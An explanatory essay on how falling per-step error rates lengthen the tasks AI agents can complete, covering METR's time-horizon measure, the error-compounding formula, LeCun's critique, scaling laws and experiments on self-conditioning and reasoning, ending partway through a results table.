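# How falling error rates lengthen the tasks AI agents can finish, and whether returns to compute accelerate as a result

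## What a task horizon is and why its growth matters

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model only produces text. The software, which researchers call a scaffold, passes that text to tools such as a command line or a web browser, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the job is finished or the budget runs out. An agent fixing a bug might read the error message, open a file, change a line and run the tests. Each of these is a step, meaning one part of a task that can go right or wrong.

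How to divide a task into steps is partly a choice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent checks the times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, applies any discounts, and then chooses. Each of these operations involves retrieving information and combining it with what the agent already has. The paper counts a retrieval and the combination that follows it as one step.

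An agent may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so saying that it "can do" tasks of some length means little without a success rate. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests leading AI models, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, with better odds on shorter tasks and worse odds on longer ones.

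The two hours measure how hard the task is, based on how long it takes a person, rather than how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in large part because they often write code in one go where a person would iterate. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. In METR's example, an agent built on GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

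The parts of a task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in the intended sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

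Kwa and colleagues used tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to hours. Identifying the shell script among four file names takes a person three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between formats, when the rules must be inferred from examples, takes just under an hour. Rewriting part of a trading simulator to run about thirty times faster on graphics processors takes eight hours.

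An agent's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Even an 80% success rate is poor for many uses. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

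The measure drew attention because of its growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to around 50 minutes in early 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart of this growth doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, and that its tasks are limited to programming and AI research. People have read the chart as a sign of anything from imminent general intelligence to the replacement of whole departments.

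Still, the horizon captures something that ordinary tests miss. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind it, said in a September 2025 episode of the AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that models could answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can answer, yet often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. His intuition was that task length tracks something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "mushy". If he is roughly right, a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and its horizon should depend heavily on its error rate on single steps.

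### Compute, algorithms and test loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These numbers have more than twenty zeros, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations used two orders of magnitude more compute than one trained with 10²⁴. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, makes the same amount of compute more effective. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) consider this progress both as less compute for the same ability and as more ability for the same compute.

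Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute grows about 4.5 times a year and the gain from algorithms about 3 times, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. Which factor contributes more is in question. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

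Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, but they are not fully independent, because some methods bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A design called mixture of experts might save a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The effect may be large, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations of this kind. Crediting such gains to algorithms alone understates compute's contribution. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists scale dependence among the limits of effective compute but keeps the concept as a useful simplification.

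The benefit of more compute is usually measured by test loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress on this measure is the key to understanding the whole arc of advances in AI. But loss improves ever more slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by a tenth, a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.70, 2.43 and then 2.19, so the improvement shrinks from 0.30 to 0.27 to 0.24 while each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Those skills are presumably a good part of what an agent needs for long tasks.

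Loss can fall faster per year even while returns to compute diminish. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to figures that OpenAI had released for its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. A developer could produce such an acceleration by training on far more compute or finding better algorithms, even if each further tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the last.

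### The argument from errors to value

Sinha and colleagues ask whether spending more on compute still makes economic sense when the loss curve shows diminishing returns. They argue that it might, because more compute produces a model that makes fewer errors per step, which lets an agent finish longer tasks. Longer tasks are worth more, since employers often pay people for their time. Returns to compute may therefore hold steady, or even rise, over a range where short tests show them shrinking.

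In a hypothetical family of models, every tenfold increase in compute halves the per-step error rate. Errors occur independently, and a single error makes the task fail.

| Training compute | Per-step error rate | Step accuracy | Steps completed at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 10× | 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 |
| 100× | 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 |
| 1,000× | 0.125% | 99.875% | 554 |

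Each time an agent's error rate per step halves, the number of steps it can chain together doubles. If the error rate starts at 1%, a short test of single steps would show a gain of half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth. Someone who looked only at that test would conclude that progress was slowing.

Each part of the argument can fail. Compute may stop reducing the errors that matter. Errors may not be independent, since an agent may catch a mistake and repair it, or may err more often once its own earlier errors are in its context. Long tasks may also fail because they are more likely to contain some part that the agent cannot do at all. And the step from length to value is an analogy with wages. Sinha and colleagues say only that the investment might be worth the cost if the length of the tasks a model can complete indicates its economic value.

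Even if all of this holds, each extra dollar an investor spends on compute buys less than the one before if value is proportional to task length. In the table, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 69 steps to the tasks the agent can finish and the second adds 139, but the second costs ten times as much. Task length grows as fast as spending only when ten times the compute makes tasks ten times longer, and here it only doubles their length. For a smaller multiple to pay as well, value would have to rise faster than length, and hourly wages give no reason to expect that.

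### Three claims about growth

Discussions of the horizon curve often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that horizons grow exponentially over time, so their doubling time stays constant. The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported is a finding of this kind, and it doesn't involve compute.

A stronger claim is that returns to compute are constant in the proportional sense, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same number, which is two in the table. The horizon *H* is then a power law in compute *C*, written *H* = *k* × *C*^γ, where *k* and γ are constants and the multiple per tenfold increase is 10^γ.

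The strongest claim is that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by more than the last one did. The first might double it, the next triple it and the one after that quadruple it. Strictly speaking, only this counts as accelerating returns to compute. To achieve it, the invented models above would need their error rate to fall from 1% to 0.5%, then to about 0.17%, then to about 0.04%. The way errors compound cannot produce this acceleration on its own, because a steady proportional fall in the error rate produces only a steady proportional rise in task length.

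*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth rate of the horizon as γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and of algorithms. A trend over time therefore reflects both how much added compute lengthens the horizon and how fast developers add it. For example, a seven-month doubling time means that horizons grow about 3.3 times a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each order of magnitude multiplies the horizon by 3.3. If developers instead raised effective compute a hundredfold a year, with the same multiple for each order of magnitude, horizons would grow almost elevenfold a year and the doubling time would drop to three and a half months. A chart of horizons over time would bend sharply upward, even though the returns to compute had not changed.

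The calendar trend could also stay straight while returns accelerated, if growth in compute slowed as the multiple rose. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant multiple from steady growth in both horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025, so their inference is only as reliable as the evidence that both grew steadily.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units that represent the same amount of improvement at every level, and that claims about big leaps or hitting a wall require such units. Human working time looks better than most measures, but its units are uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how difficulty for the AI systems rises with the time people need. He found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going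 from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. As successive models crossed that flat range, their horizons would grow by a large multiple with one tenfold increase in compute and by a smaller multiple with the next, even if the relationship between compute and ability stayed the same.

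## From error rate per step to length of task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then finishes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time.

To find how many steps the agent can chain at a success rate *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so the horizon in steps is

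*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

This is Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues, apart from rounding up to a whole step. When errors are rare, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, so the formula simplifies to *H* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / ε. The numerator is 0.693 for a 50% success rate, 0.223 for 80% and 0.010 for 99%. With an error rate of 1%, the approximation gives a 50% horizon of 69.3 steps, compared with 69.0 from the exact formula.

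| Step accuracy *p* | Per-step error rate ε | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | 99% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6 | 2.1 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and roughly ten times the horizon. Within a row, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon and 69 times the 99% horizon. Those ratios don't depend on *p*, so in this model all three horizons double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues measured 50% horizons about five times as long as 80% horizons in real agents, so the model is at best an approximation.

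The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the task. If ten steps, each with 99.9% accuracy, count as one, accuracy per step drops to 99.0% and the 50% horizon drops from 693 small steps to 69 big ones, which is the same amount of work. A horizon of 69 steps is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of a step, but a doubling of the horizon is a doubling under any definition.

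### Small gains at high accuracy

Since ε is in the denominator, halving it doubles the horizon, and each halving raises accuracy by less than the last. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds more steps the higher the accuracy already is. Going from 90.0% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step to the 50% horizon. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about eight steps, and going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347. Sinha and colleagues derive the general rule that, near perfect accuracy, the steps gained per unit of accuracy grow as 1/ε².

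They also describe the growth as sharp beyond 80% accuracy, and in their abstract they use the phrase "exponential improvements" for task length. Both descriptions can mislead. The curve is a hyperbola and does not change character at 80%, where the 50% horizon is about three steps. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% roughly doubles the horizon, as does cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%, though the second cut adds more steps. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals.

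The value of the extra steps depends on the user. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often within that interval, so her gains run out as accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants the agent to work for as long as possible at a tolerable failure rate, and his gains have no such limit. The same model improvement could therefore look negligible to her and enormous to him.

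### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

The best-known use of this formula is pessimistic. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a talk at MIT, Yann LeCun (2023) supposed that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, as PPC Land reported.

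The formula's predictions look much worse when it is applied to tokens instead of steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct output falls to one half after about 70 tokens if *e* is 1%, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%. For a 50% chance of producing 100,000 tokens without an error, *e* would have to be about seven in a million.

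LeCun's sympathisers know that *e* can fall, but they find the payoff disappointing. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, quotes the commenter Razied, who thought halving the error rate would be a remarkable achievement but that it "merely doubles" how long a model stays coherent. Sinha and colleagues start from the same doubling and find it encouraging.

LeCun fixes the error rate and lengthens the output, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially, while Sinha and colleagues fix the success rate and lower the error rate, so the output lengthens. Both results follow from the algebra. The same exponential relationship means that long tasks become feasible quite suddenly once errors are rare enough. For a task of 1,000 steps, an agent with a 1% error rate succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. With an error rate of 0.1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and with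 0.01% it succeeds 90% of the time.

So the formula alone can't show that language models are doomed. That conclusion also requires that *e* never gets small enough for the task lengths people care about, and LeCun's slides don't estimate *e* or how fast training lowers it. Razied's "merely" also depends on an assumption about how fast *e* falls. Doubling the task length is a poor return if halving the error rate takes a decade, but if halving it takes seven months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in six years.

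The formula's assumptions are also open to challenge. Miranda accepts the algebra but lists three of them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) states that the formula is accurate when errors are independent and loose otherwise.

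Whether the third assumption holds depends partly on what "correct" means. If every token must be right, a single wrong token makes the answer wrong by definition. If only the final answer matters, a model that writes a wrong sum and then corrects it has stayed within the tree of correct answers, and *e* counts only the mistakes it fails to correct. That rate could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. Sinha and colleagues adopt LeCun's assumptions only for illustration, and in their own experiments they found that accuracy did not stay constant over a long task.

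### The accuracy needed to keep the horizon doubling

Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula round and ask what step accuracy would keep the 50% horizon doubling at a steady pace. Count time *t* in doublings and start from a horizon of one step, so that *H* = 2^*t*. Putting this into *H* = −ln(2) / ln(*p*) gives ln(*p*) = −ln(2) / 2^*t*, and therefore

*p* = 2^(−1/2^*t*)

| Doublings *t* | Step accuracy | Gain since previous doubling (percentage points) | 50% horizon (steps) |
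|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 70.7% | 20.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 13.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 7.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 95.8% | 4.1 | 16 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 2.1 | 32 |
| 6 | 98.9% | 1.1 | 64 |
| 10 | 99.93% | 0.07 | 1,024 |

If task length doubles every seven months, the ten doublings in the table take just under six years. The tenth, from 512 steps to 1,024, would add less than one correct answer on a test of 1,000 single-step questions. That gain could easily go undetected, since chance alone moves the score by about as much.

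The calculation can convert any horizon curve into an accuracy curve, even if the horizon grew for some other reason. It therefore isn't evidence that rising step accuracy caused the growth METR measured.

### From compute to errors

Compute usually enters the analysis through the scaling law for test loss, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes as *L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α). Here *C* is compute (or model size, or data), *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* gets, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Plotted against *C* on logarithmic axes, *L* − *L*∞ is a straight line with slope −α. The slope can differ between experimental regimes, so the text treats the law as a local description of experiments, not a universal theorem.

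Suppose the per-step error rate follows the same kind of law without a floor, ε = *k* × *C*^(−α). Substituting this into *H* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / ε gives

*H* ≈ (ln(1/*s*) / *k*) × *C*^α

This is the power law for horizons described earlier, with γ equal to α, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 10^α. That multiple is 1.4 if α is 0.15, 2 if α is 0.3 and 3.2 if α is 0.5.

Under such a law, higher reliability takes much more compute. Raising the success rate on a 69-step task from 50% to 99% requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of 69. That takes about 4,800 times the compute if α is 0.5, and more than a million times if α is 0.3.

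Fogelson and colleagues connect errors directly to loss. A model's loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token, so if tokens are independent, it gets *T* tokens right with probability *e*^(−*LT*), where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms and *L* is the loss above its floor. For small losses the error rate is close to *L* × *T*, so halving errors means halving the loss. Using the exponent from Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study of how loss falls with compute, they estimate this takes about 90 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute would then make the tasks agents can finish only 1.4 times as long. Even if effective compute grew tenfold a year, horizons would take about two years to double, far longer than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured. If the step-counting model is right, the errors that stop agents must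 fall much faster with compute than text-prediction loss does.

Some direct evidence supports a power law in errors, but all of it comes from tests of single answers or short chains of steps. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and scored them on twelve benchmarks. After adjusting for lucky guesses, they found that −ln(accuracy) = *A* / *C*^α fitted well. Fits to the smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. Since −ln(*p*) is the denominator of the horizon formula, the horizon of an agent whose steps resembled these questions would grow as a pure power law. But a benchmark averages over easy and hard questions, and the researchers did not chain the questions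 together.

*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured errors per step in small models trained to read questions printed in an image and write their working and answers as pixels. On text tasks, the error rate per step fell along a power law, from 17.4% to 3.7% as model size grew sixtyfold. By the compounding formula, that would raise the 50% horizon from under 4 steps to about 18. A fit to models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the error rate of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2%. Each tenfold increase in size cut errors by slightly more than half. A tenfold increase in compute would cut them by less, since larger models take more compute to train on the same data.

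The exponent may depend on the kind of work. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) considers a simplified model that derails on anything that appeared only once in its training data. More data makes derailing less likely, at a rate that depends on how common rare items are. In ordinary prose they are so common that the chance of derailing barely falls as data grows. The programming problems in the study have fewer of them, so the chance falls faster, roughly inversely with the cube root of the amount of data. Ten times the data cuts it by about half. If agents fail for similar reasons, their horizons should lengthen faster in programming than in open-ended writing.

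### When the multiple rises or falls

The table below compares three hypothetical agents that all start with a 1% error rate. In the first case, errors follow a power law with α = 0.5. In the second, successive tenfold increases in compute cut errors by factors of 3, 4, 5 and 6. In the third, errors follow the same power law as in the first but can never fall below 0.1%.

| Training compute | Power law: error rate, 50% horizon | Faster than a power law: error rate, 50% horizon | Floor of 0.1%: error rate, 50% horizon |
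|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1%, 69 steps | 1%, 69 steps | 1%, 69 steps |
| 10× | 0.32%, 219 steps | 0.33%, 208 steps | 0.38%, 180 steps |
| 100× | 0.1%, 693 steps | 0.083%, 831 steps | 0.19%, 364 steps |
| 1,000× | 0.032%, 2,192 steps | 0.017%, 4,159 steps | 0.13%, 539 steps |
| 10,000× | 0.01%, 6,931 steps | 0.0028%, 24,953 steps | 0.11%, 636 steps |

Under the power law, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase. With the floor, that factor shrinks from 2.6 to 1.2, and the horizon can never pass 693 steps. After one tenfold increase, the three agents' horizons are still close, so a forecaster with data from only that range would struggle to tell which of the three patterns to expect.

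Errors could fall faster than a power law if the exponent rose. Fogelson and colleagues note that scale-dependent algorithmic progress, described earlier, has this effect. If a better method raised α from 0.3 to 0.4, a tenfold increase in compute would multiply task length by 2.5 instead of 2. A plot of successive models against their compute would then show accelerating returns, though the multiple would be constant with either method alone.

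Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, has described a faster decline in errors. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, as quoted by Superagent (2025). A nine is a step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If each nine takes the same added amount of work, errors fall exponentially with effort, which is much faster than any power law. Doubling the effort doubles the number of nines. But he was talking about engineering effort, and his remark doesn't imply that compute behaves the same way. Fogelson and colleagues also describe a "march of nines", but in their case each nine takes the same multiple of compute. Errors then follow an ordinary power law, and each equal multiple of compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor.

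Error floors are easier to find in the data but harder to interpret. When Krajewski and colleagues allowed for a ceiling on accuracy below 100%, they estimated it at 94.7% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. An agent whose steps had that ceiling would have at best an even chance of completing about 13 in a row. Seven of the twelve benchmarks showed no ceiling, and the researchers thought two of the fitted ceilings were probably wrong. They allowed for a ceiling because benchmarks contain mislabelled and ambiguous questions, which are faults in the test rather than the model. Real tasks can be ambiguous too. If an instruction has two reasonable meanings, more training won't reveal which one the user meant.

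A fitted floor can also disappear under other conditions. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of older models, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With one attempt per problem, their curve levelled off at a success rate of about 14%. Krajewski and colleagues found no ceiling on the same benchmark, using models whose training data included a good deal of mathematics. The 14% limit therefore probably reflects the Pythia models, or the range of compute they cover, more than the problems.

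The floor also disappeared for Pythia by about 100 attempts per problem, and the exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. But Schaeffer and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so an agent would benefit only if it could identify a successful attempt.

Accuracy in the middle of its range is a poor guide to whether errors will keep falling or reach a floor. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Near the top of such a curve, errors follow a power law if the ceiling is 100% and reach a floor if it is lower. While scores are around 80%, a ceiling of 99.9% would be almost impossible to distinguish from one of 100%, even though it would cap the 50% horizon at 693 steps and a 100% ceiling would impose no cap.

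Returns accelerate when measured against accuracy. In the power-law column, the first tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by 0.68 percentage points and adds 150 steps to the horizon. The second raises accuracy by only 0.22 points but adds 474 steps, about ten times as many per point. Yet each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 3.2. For that factor to rise, errors would have to fall faster than a power law, and the compounding formula gives no reason to expect that they will.

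## Error rates measured over long sequences of simple steps

The compounding formula assumes that an agent is as likely to make an error on its hundredth step as on its first. Real tasks are a poor test of this assumption because their later steps may be harder. Sinha and colleagues therefore built a task in which every step is the same and very easy.

The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the researchers name a word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running sum that starts at zero, and replies with the new sum. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The researchers supply both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so almost any wrong sum is a failure to carry out a known procedure. In the first experiment the models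 had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers scored each run in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures whether the model added the right number on the current turn, even if its previous sum was wrong. A model that replies 60 instead of 57 and then correctly adds 10 to get 70 has failed the task, but its last turn counts as correct.

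The tests covered seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

Larger models correctly completed considerably more steps, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as size increased. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any model family. The gain is still surprising because the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

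The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running sum, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Most of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the sum while doing something else.

### Planted errors

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. It may have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, and models often do worse with long inputs. The conversation also contained more of the model's own mistakes as it went on, which might have led the model to make more.

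To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote false chat histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors, which shows that the errors themselves also do harm. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

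Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in those histories. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they got worse as the share of errors rose, just as smaller models did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, including patterns of errors.

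Later work supports the effect, with qualifications. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 10–42% after models saw one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five. More than three quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. But planted mistakes are often ones the model would never have made. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that when a model saw the failure of a move it was already likely to choose, it became less likely to choose that move again, though it often still did. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how much a model's own errors hurt it. Model size may also matter more in other kinds of work. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing small coding models their own failed program lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points, while showing them solutions to other problems did not lower their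 scores. Seeing its own failed program did not harm a model with 7 billion parameters.

Agents also repeat their earlier mistakes in more realistic settings, though this is harder to measure. Sinha and colleagues read through annotated agent failures on three benchmarks and found this pattern in roughly 48% of those from ALFWorld (simulated household chores), 33% from WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% from GAIA (research questions for a general assistant). They acknowledge that these are judgement calls. An agent's errors also affect more than its chat history. Deleting the record of a bad edit leaves the file broken, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that such cleaning can backfire.

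### What rising errors do to the horizon

Suppose the error rate on step *i* is ε*ᵢ*, given that every earlier step was right. The chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is then

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε*ₙ*) ≈ *e*^−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₙ*)

The 50% horizon is the step at which the per-step error rates add up to 0.693. If the rate is constant, this gives the earlier formula. The table compares an agent whose error rate stays constant with one whose error rate rises by the same amount at every step.

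| Error rate on the first step | Constant rate: 50% horizon | Rate rises by the first-step amount each step: 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.05% | 1,386 steps | 52 steps |

The two agents in each row would score the same on a test of single steps. Halving the error rate at every step multiplies the second agent's horizon by only 1.4, not 2. So if errors rise this way, falling error rates lengthen the tasks an agent can finish by much less than the simple formula predicts. But a training method that removed the rise would lengthen the horizon nineteenfold in the first row, without improving first-step accuracy.

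Self-conditioning does not affect this calculation because it begins only after a mistake, when the task has already failed. The horizons in the running-sum experiment end at the first mistake, so self-conditioning cannot have shortened them. Any rise in errors before that point must have another cause, such as the growing context. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that an agent could still complete after a mistake, because it turns one repairable mistake into many.

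### Reasoning before answering

Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, to train some models to write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when reasoning was switched on. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

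They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may start fresh on each turn. Merely prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing models only the most recent turns reduced it, but that works here because the last sum contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

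Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time, which is an 80% horizon in steps. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reach four words at that accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, reached more than 100. The last column below gives the constant error rate that would produce each horizon under the compounding formula.

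| Model | 80% horizon (steps in one turn) | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

By the same conversion, reasoning cut DeepSeek's error rate from above 5% to about 0.2%. The formula correctly converts that drop into a horizon at least 25 times longer, but it doesn't predict the drop itself, which a forecaster extrapolating from models without reasoning would have missed.

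Adding a list of numbers is a slightly odd test of sequential work, because the order doesn't matter and a model could in principle add many of them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern. Models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but did much better with it.

All these figures come from models released by 2025. GPT-5 also completed the deepest chains in a separate test, reported in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026). The time horizons that METR measures have grown severalfold since GPT-5, so current models can probably complete far more steps than the table shows.

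Even fairly small models can now follow simple chains of more than 100 steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models on chains of up to 128 "if A, then B" deductions over random symbols. At the full length, gpt-oss:20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, got every valid trial right. Three other reasoning models scored 95%, 85% and 70%. A constant error rate of less than 0.3% per deduction would explain even the lowest score.

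### Where a constant error rate fits

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, tested the compounding formula directly. They gave five models puzzles of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials at each length, and estimated a constant per-step accuracy for each model on each type of puzzle. In one type, the model must track seven variables while a series of operations changes their values. In another, it must rotate and rearrange the contents of a three-by-three grid.

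The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on both types. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated step accuracy was 98.7% for the variables and 92.9% for the grid.

| Steps | Variables: measured | Variables: formula | Grid: measured | Grid: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 8% | 23% |
| 30 | 58% | 68% | 10% | 11% |
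| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 3% |

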